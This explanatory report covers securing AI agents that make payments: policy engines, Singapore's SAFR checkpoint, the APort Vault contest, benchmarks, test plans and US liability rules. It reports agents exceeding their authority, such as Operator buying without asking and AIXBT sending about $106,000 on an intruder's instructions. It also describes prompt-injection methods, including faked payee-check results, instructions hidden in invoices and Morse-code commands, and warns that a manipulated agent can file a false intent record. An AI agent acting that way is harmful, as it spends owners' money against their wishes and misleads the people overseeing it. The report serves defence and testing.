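| Type of payment, 2024 | Fraud per 100,000 euros |
|---|---|
| All bank transfers | About 1 euro |
| Unauthenticated transfers to a trusted payee | About 4 euros |
| Transfers through secure corporate systems | About 10 cents |
| All remote card payments | 91 euros |
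| Remote card payments started by the merchant under a mandate | 120 to 150 euros |

Both arrangements have more fraud than average. This doesn't prove that approving a payee once is dangerous, because these groups differ from the average payment in other ways too. The transfers may have more fraud because fraudsters talk their victims into adding them to the trusted list, after which nothing interrupts the later payments. Although the amounts are small, they are a reason for an agent's owner to take more care when adding a payee than when approving a single bill.

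### Why authentication does little against scams

In an authorised push payment scam, the victim loses money even though authentication works as designed. The studio's owner, convinced that the printer has changed banks, opens the genuine app, sees the new account and the amount of 480 dollars, and approves the payment with a fingerprint. Dynamic linking then ensures that exactly 480 dollars goes to the account the owner approved, which belongs to the fraudster.

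Manipulation of the payer has become the main kind of transfer fraud in Europe. It accounted for 65% of fraudulent transfers by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB, and customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud. In card fraud, the fraudster usually places the order with stolen details, which is what authentication was meant to prevent. The EBA (2025) concludes that authentication still works against the older types of fraud and that manipulation of payers needs new measures.

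Criminals also exploit the authentication step. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*, which covers the European Payments Council's annual threat survey, lists fraud in setting up digital wallets among current techniques. Typically, the fraudster adds the victim's card to a wallet on the fraudster's own phone and gets the victim to approve it, for instance by posing as the bank. A fraudster could use the same trick to get a victim to approve the fraudster's AI agent. The approval screen for a new agent should therefore state plainly that approval will let software spend the customer's money.

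Banks try to stop customers from paying scammers by showing them warnings. The most informative studies of warnings are about web browsers. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. When the browser blocked the page until people chose what to do, 79% heeded the warning. Only one person heeded a passive warning that left the page usable. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million real browser warnings and found that users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's.

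So people do heed warnings that interrupt them, and the design of the warning matters. A confirmation for an agent's payment should also stop the payment, not just show a yellow banner. But payers in a scam often have someone on the phone telling them to expect the warning and ignore it. The people in these browser studies did not, so the results are probably too optimistic for this kind of fraud.

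A warning is more likely to work if it contradicts the fraudster's story. Fraudsters can explain away "This could be a scam" more easily than "Your bank will never ask you to move money to keep it safe", at least until they adapt their scripts. When a supplier's details change, the screen could include a question about whether the owner has phoned the supplier on the old number, and the Approve button could stay unavailable until a second person records that call. An owner who works alone could have an outside bookkeeper record it.

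## Enforcing the rules outside the model and testing them

The simplest way to apply the studio's rules is to write them into the agent's instructions: "Pay only the nine suppliers on this list, and never more than 2,000 dollars." The agent will probably comply most of the time, but it may misread the rules, lose track of them during a long task or let someone persuade it to ignore them. The next version of the agent's model may also follow the same instructions less reliably.

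A policy engine applies the same rule as code and doesn't read the conversation, so it blocks a forbidden order even if someone has persuaded the agent to place it. Cuneo and colleagues recommend that, where feasible, organisations also enforce any prohibition with serious consequences independently of how the agent interprets it.

The written instruction is still useful because it reduces pointless requests and can cover conditions the engine cannot test, such as not buying supplies the studio already has.

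### One request through the engine

Suppose the agent wants to pay the printer's 480-dollar invoice. The agent has no bank login. A separate payment service has it and accepts orders only from the engine. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks to pay "the printer" 480 dollars for a particular invoice. This request moves no money.
2. The engine identifies the agent from its credential and loads the owner's current rules.
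3. It takes the printer's account number from the owner's list and collects the other facts it needs, such as the result of the bank's fraud check and the amount already spent this month.
4. It works out what the agent may do for this customer and this task.
5. It applies the rules and returns allow, deny or escalate.
6. If the outcome is allow, it reserves 480 dollars of the budget, confirms the reservation and checks the permission one last time.
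7. The payment service sends the order to the bank.
8. The engine compares the bank's confirmation with the order and records the result.

An agent's permissions are harder to work out when several parties limit them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that helps a bank's customer-service representative. The agent may take an action only if the customer has authorised it, the representative is permitted to take it and the task requires it. If the customer allows payments of up to 2,000 dollars and the representative may send up to 1,000, the agent's limit is 1,000. If the task is to pay a 480-dollar bill, the limit falls to 480. The agent can't act on another customer's account, because that customer has authorised nothing.

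The last check comes after the engine reserves the money because the owner may cancel the mandate during the reservation, and a check at this point can catch the cancellation. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026), a design for agents in financial markets, also puts the final authorisation after the reservation.

### When the engine is down

The studio has to decide in advance what happens to payments when the engine doesn't respond. The safer choice is to fail closed, which means that no payment goes ahead without a decision. Letting the agent pay directly until the engine is back would get bills paid on time, but an attacker could exploit this by overloading the engine with requests and then sending a forged invoice.

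AEGIS, an undated specification for an engine of this kind, shows how detailed these choices can be:

| What fails | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| The policy engine or the risk-scoring software | A person decides |
| The engine takes too long (250 milliseconds by default) | It doesn't go ahead |
| The audit log | The engine denies it, unless a backup can store the record |
| The rule file is corrupt | The engine denies everything except emergency actions |

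AEGIS is only an example, and it comes with no test results. Sending requests to a person when the engine is down works only if separate software can hold the payment and show it to that person, because an approval screen run by the engine would go down too.

If the rule engine fails closed, an outage delays bill payments. This is a minor problem for a studio with a dozen bills a month, since the owner can log in to the bank and pay an urgent one by hand. A firm that runs payroll through an agent would need a backup engine with the same rules.

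### The safeguards from Singapore's BuildFin.ai

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). It came out of BuildFin.ai, an initiative MAS runs with the industry. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names eight companies that helped develop it: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

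SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent submits a structured record, the "governance envelope", of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the four components that process it:

- Agent identity matches the request to a registered agent before anything else happens.
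- The controls repository holds the rules, which come from law, the institution's policies, its products and the user's mandate.
- The disposition engine applies the rules and returns one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
- The audit log records every decision in a form that reveals tampering.

"Observe" lets the action go ahead but flags it for monitoring. That may suit a card payment, which the studio can dispute later. With an instant payment, somebody finds out about the problem after the money has gone.

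Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists five factors that the engine weighs: whether the action is reversible, the amount of money, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. A 480-dollar instant payment to a new account would be harder to reverse and more unusual than a 480-dollar card purchase from a regular shop. Boksic also reports that the rules combine exact tests, such as spending limits, with tests specific to AI, such as whether the agent's evidence is good enough, which often give only a probability. A bank should use the AI-specific tests to escalate more payments, never to waive a hard limit, because a persuasive forgery may look like good evidence.

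Because the agent fills in the envelope, a manipulated agent can submit a false report that is perfectly consistent, a weakness that Boksic says the white paper itself raises. He recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's requests. His company, Treblle, sells software that makes such records, but the recommendation is sound. The studio's log should take the amount and account from the order and the bank's confirmation, not from the agent's report.

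Fintech News Singapore describes two ways a firm can install the checkpoint. The agent's own software can produce a record before each action, or a gateway can intercept the agent's outgoing calls to other systems. A gateway should be harder for a manipulated agent to skip, unless the agent also has the owner's bank password.

SAFR isn't binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) states that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what such guidance might contain. Several firms, including Mastercard, Visa and OCBC, have contributed case studies showing that the design can fit real payment work. The published accounts of these studies don't include the number of bad payments the checkpoint stopped.

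MAS has since moved towards trials. By 9 October it had released an open-source version of SAFR for firms to experiment with (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). On 19 November its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a "know your agent" protocol, which would show a bank whom an agent represents, what it may do and how reliable it is (The Straits Times, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). He also announced a test environment for payments and corporate treasury work. *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, in The Business Times, reports that in the treasury trials the company will set the mandate and the bank will set the controls.

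The protocol may help with a problem raised in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). A firm can enforce strict limits on its agent that no one outside the firm can inspect, so a supplier or bank dealing with the agent has to take them on trust. The paper proposes a separate document that states what the agent may do and how well the firm has tested those limits.

### The APort Vault experiment

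*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the largest published test of a policy engine for agent payments. The test began as a public contest between March and August 2026, with 6,500 dollars in prizes, in which people tried to talk an agent at a simulated bank into sending money where it shouldn't go. They opened 1,128 sessions and made 4,371 attacks, almost all of them in one week in March.

Uchibeke then replayed these attacks against 14 models from eight AI developers, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. He sent each attack in two forms, either the attacker's final message alone or the whole sequence of messages. He also ran the attacks with and without a policy engine between the agent's request and the payment, keeping the models, their instructions and their settings the same. In all, 225,964 runs completed.

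The engine applied a written list of permissions, which Uchibeke calls a passport. The contest had five policy levels, and each attack ran only at the level for which someone wrote it:

| Level | What the passport permits | Runs with a payment request, no engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payments to anyone, up to 50,000 dollars | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three listed payees, up to 2,500 dollars | 3.0% |
| 3 | One listed payee, up to 500 dollars, with a daily cap | 0.1% |
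| 4 | One listed payee, up to 1,000 dollars, with caps and an audit code | 79.4% |
| 5 | No payments | 25.3% |

The 79.4% at Level 4 looks alarming but has a dull explanation. The agent's instructions there permit documented payments to the listed payee, and most requests were for exactly that. At Level 5 the instructions told the agent to call the payment tool and promised that a guard would stop the payment, so its results don't show how easily attackers can fool a model. Only Levels 2 to 4 permit some payees and forbid others, which makes them the useful comparison:

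| Levels 2 to 4 | Without the engine | With the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with an executed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden payee | 140 | 0 |

Without the engine, about one run in 550 ended with a payment to a forbidden payee. With it, none did, even though the engine denied only 187 of the 25,640 payment requests it evaluated. It denied 148 for a forbidden payee, 17 for an invalid amount, 13 for exceeding a limit and 9 for a missing audit code. The 25,370 runs with payments are less varied than they look, though, because 24,814 of them were at Level 4, which has a single permitted payee.

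Some runs had no counterpart in the other condition. In those that did, where the same model received the same attack in the same form, 105 payments went to forbidden payees without the engine and none with it. The models requested payments almost equally often in both conditions.

One method accounts for 112 of the 140 failures. The attacker wrote a message that imitated the result of the bank's payee check, so the agent treated the payee as already approved. This worked on seven of the 14 models, and almost only when the agent received the whole sequence of messages. It had no effect on the engine, because the engine looked up the payee on the actual list.

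The engine also had to withstand repeated requests, because models often tried again after a refusal. At Level 5 it denied 9,385 requests in 4,960 runs, or nearly two per run. The check was fast enough not to be a problem. Uchibeke cites a median of 53 milliseconds from his earlier paper, while the agents' median time per run ranged from about 8 to 67 seconds.

### Why the zero comes with an upper bound

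A system can still fail after passing every test. If its true chance of failure in each test is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so statisticians use 3 ÷ n as the upper bound on p at 95% confidence, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

The bound should use the 790 sessions as n, which gives 3 ÷ 790, or 0.38%. The 69,297 runs are not independent. There are about 88 per session, because Uchibeke sent each attack to many models in two forms and contestants often tried several versions of one idea, and these related runs tend to succeed or fail together. Treating them as independent would give a bound of 0.0043%, which is far too low.

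The 140 failures in the runs without the engine came from 24 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. In those runs, 3.0% of sessions led to a payment to a forbidden payee on at least one model. With the engine, no sessions did, and the upper bound on the rate is 0.38%.

Even this bound applies only to attackers like the ones in the contest. It also assumes that sessions are independent, but one person may have opened several.

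### Objections to the experiment and the author's replies

Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the product he tested, and he designed, ran and analysed the experiment himself. He acknowledges the conflict of interest but says his main result depends on which payments executed, not on anyone's judgement. He also filed his analysis plan before the runs finished and has released the data and the analysis script, so critics can recompute the main figures. These points respond well to the suspicion that he miscounted, but less well to the worry that he set up a test his product was bound to pass.

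That worry is partly justified, because the engine refuses payees who aren't on the list and the main measure counts payments to those same payees. Only a bug or a way around the engine could have produced a failure. Uchibeke says this about Level 5, where the engine denies everything because the passport lacks permission to pay, but he treats Levels 2 to 4 as a measured effect. Those results are better seen as a large software test, which the engine passed. He concedes that such an engine fails if the rules are wrong or too broad, or if the agent can bypass it.

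The test also used a local copy of the engine instead of the hosted version. The two agreed on all 100 sample cases, but the local copy required an audit code at Level 4 that the published rules don't enforce.

Five of the 14 models made no payments to forbidden payees at Levels 2 to 4 even without the engine, so a business might choose one of those and skip the engine. Uchibeke gives three reasons against this:

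- All 14 models requested payments in 33% to 40% of comparable runs, and whether a request named a permitted payee depended on the attack and the list.
- The models' behaviour at Level 1, where they had only their own judgement, doesn't predict which of them failed at Levels 2 to 4.
- Contestants competing for 6,500 dollars don't represent the most that an attacker would try.

His point about request rates is the weakest, because by his own account the instructions permitted most of the requested payments. His point about effort is much stronger. The replays sent new models old messages that couldn't change in response to their replies. A real attacker would adapt, so the failure rate without an engine could be much higher. Statistics alone can't distinguish the engine from the five best models, since each of them also had no failures in roughly 790 sessions, which gives the same upper bound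 of 0.38% on the failure rate. The better argument for the engine is that anyone can read its rule and see why it refuses a payee, which nobody can do with a model.

Every request in the experiment came from an attack, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the engine would refuse a legitimate payment. Uchibeke therefore warns against treating the 99.3% of requests the engine allowed as a sign of usefulness.

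It also doesn't show that the allowed payments were harmless. All of them followed an attacker's messages, and Uchibeke didn't judge whether any had a genuine purpose. He says that finding a payee on the list shows where the money went, but not whether the person asking was entitled to send it. His paper also defines "unpermitted transfer" more narrowly than this report does. At Levels 2 to 4 he counts only payments to a forbidden payee, so the main result leaves out any payments over the limit that an agent without the engine made to a listed payee.

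Another difference is that the contestants talked to the agent directly, as a customer would, while the studio has more reason to fear text hidden in an invoice.

### Other tests of financial agents

AgentDojo uses 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests to measure how often instructions planted in hidden text redirect an agent. LLMail-Inject (2025) used a public contest, as Uchibeke did, and collected 208,095 attempts from 839 participants. It measures whether the planted text reaches and manipulates the model, not whether money moves.

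*FinVault* (2026) comes closer to a bank's work by placing agents in simulated financial systems where their actions take effect. In a scenario about international transfers, an attacker tries to get the agent to pay despite a sanctions match, to split a large transfer so that it avoids a reporting threshold, or to ignore the fact that an invoice exceeds the contract amount. The agent has to notice all of this itself. A policy engine could take over most of these checks if it received the sanctions result and the invoice and contract amounts, kept a running total of transfers, and gave the agent no way to override a refusal.

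*ATBench* (2026) labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. In one example labeled unsafe, a user asks an agent to pay 150 dollars to a regular supplier. The agent looks up the supplier and finds that the account belongs to a company with another name, but pays anyway. An allowlist of supplier names wouldn't have stopped the payment, because the supplier's name was right. The engine would also have to check that the account holder's name matches the supplier's.

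*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) covers fraud by payees the rules permit, which APort Vault leaves out. It tests whether software can detect overcharging, duplicate bills, payments split to stay under a limit, and sellers who behave honestly at first to build trust. Identity checks don't help here, because the payee is who it claims to be. In the paper's test of garak, a security scanner for language models, the scanner detected an attempt to manipulate the model but not the payment fraud. However, the same person wrote both the frauds and the detector, so a good score could partly reflect how well the detector fits that person's habits.

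Some evidence comes from real deployments, but outsiders can't examine it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) draws on an agent in use at a financial institution, which keeps the operational records confidential. The paper publishes a test suite and sample controls with invented data. Neither these tests nor APEX, the simulation of spending limits, repeats APort Vault's comparison of the same attacks with and without an engine, and no independent team appears to have done so.

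### A test plan for the studio

A business can learn a lot about its own engine by sending it forbidden orders directly, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The tester doesn't have to persuade a model to send them. In APort Vault, thousands of runs produced only 148 requests that the engine denied because of the payee, and a tester could send that many directly in a minute.

Suppose the studio's engine allows listed suppliers up to 500 dollars a bill. It escalates larger bills, new accounts and any payment that takes a supplier's monthly total above 1,000 dollars, and it denies anything above 2,000. The tests might be:

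| Test | What the tester sends | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary amounts | 500.00, 500.01, 2,000.00 and 2,000.01 dollars | Allow, escalate, escalate, deny |
| Split payment | A 1,500-dollar bill as three payments of 500, with different invoice numbers | Escalate the third |
| Changed payee | The printer's name with a new account number | Escalate |
| Concurrent requests | Two payments of 480 at once, with 500 left in the day's budget | Allow only one |
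| Repeated request | The same denied order 20 times | Deny every time |
| Outage | An order while the engine, the log or the fraud check is off | No payment without a person's decision |
| Bypass | An order sent to the bank with the agent's own credential | The bank refuses |
| Ordinary payments | Last year's 144 bills | The decision the owner would have made |

Each boundary test should start with an unused budget, or a different rule may produce the right result for the wrong reason. The tester should also try zero, a negative amount and a missing currency. Someone other than the person who wrote the rules should write down the expected results beforehand, because if one person writes both, any misunderstanding of the mandate will appear in the rules and the expected results, and the test will pass.

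Most of these tests need only one run, because a deterministic engine gives the same result for the same order and the same stored data. But the tester has to repeat tests of concurrent requests hundreds of times, because whether the engine wrongly approves two simultaneous payments depends on timing differences of a few milliseconds.

Cuneo and colleagues insist that tests use the actual connection between the systems. The bypass test is meant to catch cases where an engine passes every test on a developer's laptop but the installed agent still has an old credential that works directly at the bank.

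The ordinary bills show how much the engine would hold up legitimate payments. They should include unusual but genuine ones, such as the annual insurance premium, a rush job at double the usual price, and a supplier who really has changed banks. The studio can then run the engine in shadow mode, in which it records its decisions on real payments without blocking any. *Context Is Not Authority* sets out a similar sequence for new rules: test cases with known answers, then shadow mode, then live use with a way to go back to the old rules. Until the engine goes live, the owner still has to approve every payment.

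### What to measure and how many tests it takes

For a proportion, such as the share of bills that the engine wrongly refuses, the number of tests needed is roughly

n = 4 × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the expected proportion and m is the acceptable margin of error either way, at 95% confidence. For an event that should never happen, the rule of three gives the required sample size.

| Measure | What to count | Tests needed |
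|---|---|---|
| Unpermitted transfers | Independent attacks after which money moved against any rule | 300 without a failure to show a rate below 1%; 3,000 for 0.1% |
| Harmful payments stopped | Planted harmful payments that didn't execute | 100 for a margin of 10 points; 400 for 5 points |
| Wrongful refusals | Ordinary payments that the engine denied | About 1,600 for a margin of half a point, if the rate is near 1% |
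| Escalations | Ordinary payments that went to a person | About 900 for a margin of 2 points, if the rate is near 10% |
| Concurrency failures | Pairs of requests that overspent the budget | 300 without a failure to show a rate below 1% |
| Delay | The median, and the slowest 1% of checks | 1,000, which leaves ten in the slowest 1% |

The studio's bank has to use planted harmful payments for the test. If one real payment in 1,000 is harmful, the bank would have to wait for about 100,000 payments to see 100 harmful ones. The bank should also report results for each kind of harm separately. If 80 of 100 planted payments go to unknown accounts and the other 20 overpay real suppliers, a simple allowlist stops 80% of the planted payments but none of the overpayments. Testing each of the four kinds of harmful transfer 100 times takes 400 planted payments.

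A report should also give the total dollar value of harmful payments made and of legitimate payments refused. APEX gives neither total. There is no standard sample size for estimating these totals, because one large payment can outweigh hundreds of small ones, so the report should list the largest payments individually.

The tester should take the test results from the bank's records. Uchibeke also had two AI models judge from the transcripts whether an unpermitted transfer had happened. One found 99.1% of the confirmed cases, but the other found only 64.4%.

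The studio is too small to produce most of these numbers itself. If the engine handles a year's 144 bills without wrongly refusing any, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.1%, or about three bills a year. Collecting 1,600 bills would take eleven years. The studio should ask its bank or software provider for results, including the number of tests behind each percentage and the number of separate attackers or sessions behind each attack figure.

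The studio can still check changes on its own. Before a new rule goes live, it can run the same 144 bills through the old and new rules and look at every bill whose outcome differs. A new version of the model needs a different test, because the agent may fill in orders differently even though the engine's rules haven't changed. The studio then has to give the agent the original invoices again and compare its new orders with what the studio actually paid.

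## Stopping a bad payment, recovering the money and deciding who bears the loss

An engine that passes all its tests can still let a harmful payment through, for example if the owner has added a fraudster to the allowlist. Suppose the studio's owner gets a bank alert at ten past nine in the morning. The agent has sent $1,900 to an account the owner doesn't recognise, and two more payments are due that afternoon.

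### What to do, and in what order

1. **Revoke the agent's access.** The owner cancels its credential at the bank. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because an agent that is following planted instructions may carry on. If it has the owner's password, the owner has to change the password on a device that the agent can't reach and log out every open session.
2. **Freeze pending payments.** Cancelling a credential doesn't necessarily cancel the orders that the bank has already accepted.
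3. **Phone the bank**, on a number from the card or a statement, and say that the agent no longer has authority to make payments.
4. **Ask for a recall or open a dispute**, depending on the type of payment.
5. **Preserve the records** before deleting the agent or closing its account.

With an instant payment, two people should share the first three steps if possible, because the recipient may move the money on within minutes.

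The phone call also affects who is legally liable. Under Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers, a customer who has given someone access to an account generally remains liable for that person's transfers until the customer notifies the bank. Under the version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May, the authority of people the customer has authorised similarly ends only after the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act on the notice. If an owner switches off an agent in its own app at 9:10 but doesn't phone the bank until 11:00, the owner may have to bear the loss from any payment made in between. The National Law Review advises banks to prepare staff scripts for recording the agent's name and provider during such calls, and to consider ways to replace credentials and reset registered devices on request.

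Victims of ordinary payment fraud can recover a lot of money if they report it quickly. A team at the FBI's IC3 asks banks to freeze stolen transfers. In 2024 it acted on about 3,000 complaints involving $848 million and got $562 million (66%) frozen. The team chose which cases to pursue, so the typical victim probably recovers less.

If the agent has paid a real supplier twice, the owner should phone the supplier and ask for a refund or a credit on the next bill. Reporting the payment as fraud would be false, and it could get the supplier's account frozen, which would hurt a business the studio depends on.

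### The records that settle a dispute

The studio, its bank and the agent's provider may later disagree about who made the mistake. Five records matter most:

| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The mandate, with its date and version | What the owner permitted |
| The version of the policy rules in force | How someone had translated that permission into rules |
| The engine's decision and the data behind it | Why the engine allowed, denied or escalated the order |
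| The confirmation, exactly as the screen displayed it | What the owner saw and approved |
| The payment order and the bank's confirmation | What the bank received and what it sent |

Suppose the owner meant to allow $200 and the bank sent $900. Reading the records in order shows where the figure changed. If the mandate already contains $900, the mistake happened before or during signing. If the mandate has $200 and the rule has $900, whoever wrote the rule got it wrong. If the owner confirmed $200 and the order has $900, something altered the order after the approval. If the order has $200, the bank made the error.

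The bank usually has only the record of the payment. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), on a November 2026 banking conference, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The customer or the agent's provider therefore has to supply the mandate, the record of that authorisation. It has to establish what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. Goodwin warns providers that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough.

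The studio should also save the invoice or message that led to the payment, since hidden text in it may explain what happened. It needs to keep its own copies where the agent can't edit them, for at least as long as the studio can bring a claim. For US business transfers, that is generally up to a year after the bank reports the payment to the customer.

### Documented losses in 2025 and 2026

Few cases are well documented. Most known cases involve crypto tokens, perhaps because anyone can look up those transfers on a public ledger, whereas a bank has no reason to publicise a customer's loss.

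In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Without asking him, it bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and tip, using the card stored in his grocery account. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked first.

The following month, an intruder got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that posts about crypto and had its own wallet. According to its maintainer, the intruder queued two instructions, and the agent sent 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000. The table also lists the trading agent that misread a stranger's post and the attack on Grok and Bankrbot.

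| Case | Amount | Cause | Recovery | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, 2025 | 31 dollars | The agent bought when asked only to search | Unclear; the eggs arrived | A confirmation that the model couldn't skip |
| AIXBT, 2025 | About 106,000 dollars | An intruder gave the agent instructions | None known | A hard limit on each transfer, and better protection of the control panel |
| Trading agent, 2026 | About 450,000 dollars | The agent lost its memory of the session and misread a post | Unclear; it depended on the recipient | A hard limit or an allowlist |
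| Grok and Bankrbot | About 150,000 dollars | An outsider hid an instruction in Morse code | Unclear; it depended on the recipient | An allowlist that the agent couldn't change |

The token values are market prices at the time. Selling a large amount of a thinly traded token pushes its price down, so the thieves or strangers who received the tokens may have made much less than these amounts.

None of the four cases involves a bank transfer, so they don't show how banks handle an agent's mistake. No court appears to have ruled on such a mistake yet. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that US lawyers expect litigation. Participants in the roundtable summarised by Clifford Chance expected some of the early cases to involve agents that run up large costs while legitimately doing what the user asked.

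### An agent that spends 900 dollars instead of 200

Suppose a customer in the US tells an agent to buy an office chair for up to $200, and the agent buys one for $900. The shop delivers it. Who bears the loss depends on how the agent paid and on whether the customer is a consumer or a business.

| How the agent paid | Main law | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account | Regulation E | The customer, if they gave the agent their login |
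| With a consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | The shop, if the customer validly rejects the chair; otherwise the customer |
| By bank transfer from a business account | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The business, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure |

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave a card, password or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised to make transfers. Under the official commentary, this exclusion applies even when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. If it also applies to AI agents, the customer bears the whole 900 dollars.

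If the transfer counts as unauthorised, the customer usually loses at most 50 dollars if they report a lost or stolen means of access within two business days of learning of the loss or theft, and at most 500 if they report later. They can lose more if they also leave a transfer on their statement unreported for 60 days. For a customer who reports promptly, whether the transfer counts as unauthorised therefore makes a difference of 850 dollars. They would also have to give up the chair, since keeping it is a benefit.

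Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at 50 dollars, but use is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable for others to believe the person could act. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. One Citibank card agreement also makes the cardholder liable for transactions by other people they let use the account, even if the cardholder didn't intend to be responsible for them.

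Unlike bank account holders, cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The shop delivered exactly the chair the agent ordered, so the customer would have to reject it promptly rather than complain after using it for a month. The customer has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to write to the card issuer. If the dispute succeeds, the shop normally bears the loss, and a shop with too many such disputes risks penalties from its payment processor. Goodwin expects some customers who merely dislike an agent's choice to claim that the shop did not deliver as agreed.

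**Article 4A** governs business transfers, and every US state has adopted it in much the same form. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a login with a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by a payment order even if it did not authorise it. A business can avoid this by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments or anyone who got access through the business. That will be hard to prove if the business gave its AI agent the login.

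However, the bank must also follow any written agreement or instruction that restricts which orders it may accept. If the studio and its bank have agreed in writing that the agent may send no more than 200 dollars, and the bank accepts an order for 900, it can't rely on the security procedure alone. A limit recorded only in the studio's software doesn't have this effect, so the studio should ask its bank to adopt the most important limits too.

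The customer can also claim against the agent's provider. US payment law leaves this dispute to contract and general legal principles, and Goodwin sees it as the main legal risk. A recorded limit of 200 dollars makes the overspending easy to prove, but the provider's terms may cap what the provider owes. Small overspends will probably cause more arguments than large ones. Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable discussed an agent with a limit of 200 pounds that finds the right product for 202. Some customers would want the agent to buy it, but a policy engine has to refuse.

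### Does lending a login authorise the excess?

Law firms disagree about how clear the law is on who bears the loss. Goodwin considers the question largely settled between customers and banks, because a customer who hands over credentials is responsible for how they are used unless the customer has told the bank to stop or the bank has breached its own security procedures. Klungness and colleagues at Fenwick consider it unresolved under Regulation E.

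The case for Goodwin's view is that the customer chose the agent, gave it the login and could have set a lower limit, while the bank received a correct password and could not have known about the 200 dollars. If customers could disown any purchase above a private limit, the bank would have to cover losses from agents breaking instructions it had never seen.

One objection is that the rule concerns a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A bank can reasonably reply that if a company runs the agent, the customer gave the login to that company. If the customer runs the agent on their own computer, arguably nobody else started the transfer, and the customer used a tool that worked badly.

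Prompt injection is a stronger objection. Under the commentary to Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access by fraud. Someone who hides instructions in a web page never obtains the customer's password, but gains control of the agent that has it. The customer gave that person no authority, so the comparison with a relative who overspends seems strained. A bank would reply that the order still came from the agent the customer had chosen.

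The customer also has a stronger case if the agent had its own credential with a 200-dollar limit recorded at the bank, because the bank knew the limit and could have enforced it. US law puts the burden of proof on the bank in a lawsuit over whether a consumer's transfer was authorised.

Under the current wording, a consumer who shared a password will probably lose a dispute if the agent simply overspent. The consumer has a much more arguable case if the agent was hijacked. The bank's defence would be weakest if it ignored a limit in its own records.

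### The banks' new terms

Several large US banks have written their answer into their customer agreements:

| Bank | In force | Position on third-party agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | 24 November 2026 | Customers use them at their own risk, and the bank disclaims any duty to monitor them |
| Chase | 1 January 2027 | Giving an agent access authorises everything it does |
| Citi | Updated by November 2026 | Customers who grant access are responsible for what the agent does |
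| PNC | December 2026 | Agents may not make transactions unless PNC specifically permits it |

The details on Wells Fargo and Chase come from the National Law Review, those on Citi from a spokesperson quoted by TechRadar, and those on PNC from EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*. Citi's change covers only third-party agents. TechRadar reports that customers face no extra liability when they use the bank's own AI tools.

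According to the National Law Review, Wells Fargo's terms deem every transaction that an agent initiates to be authorised by the customer. The bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says only that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as if they came from the customer. The May version of the terms already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorised, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits that. The new section extends much the same treatment to software.

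*Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that the retailer Target treats purchases by a customer's agent as authorised.

None of these contracts can override federal consumer protections. A consumer can't sign away rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, and no agreement can raise a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers above the regulation's limits. Whatever the contract provides, a consumer keeps these protections:

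- After the customer notifies the bank that an agent has lost its authority, the bank can't keep treating its transfers as authorised.
- If a criminal steals the login and connects an agent of their own, the customer hasn't authorised anything.
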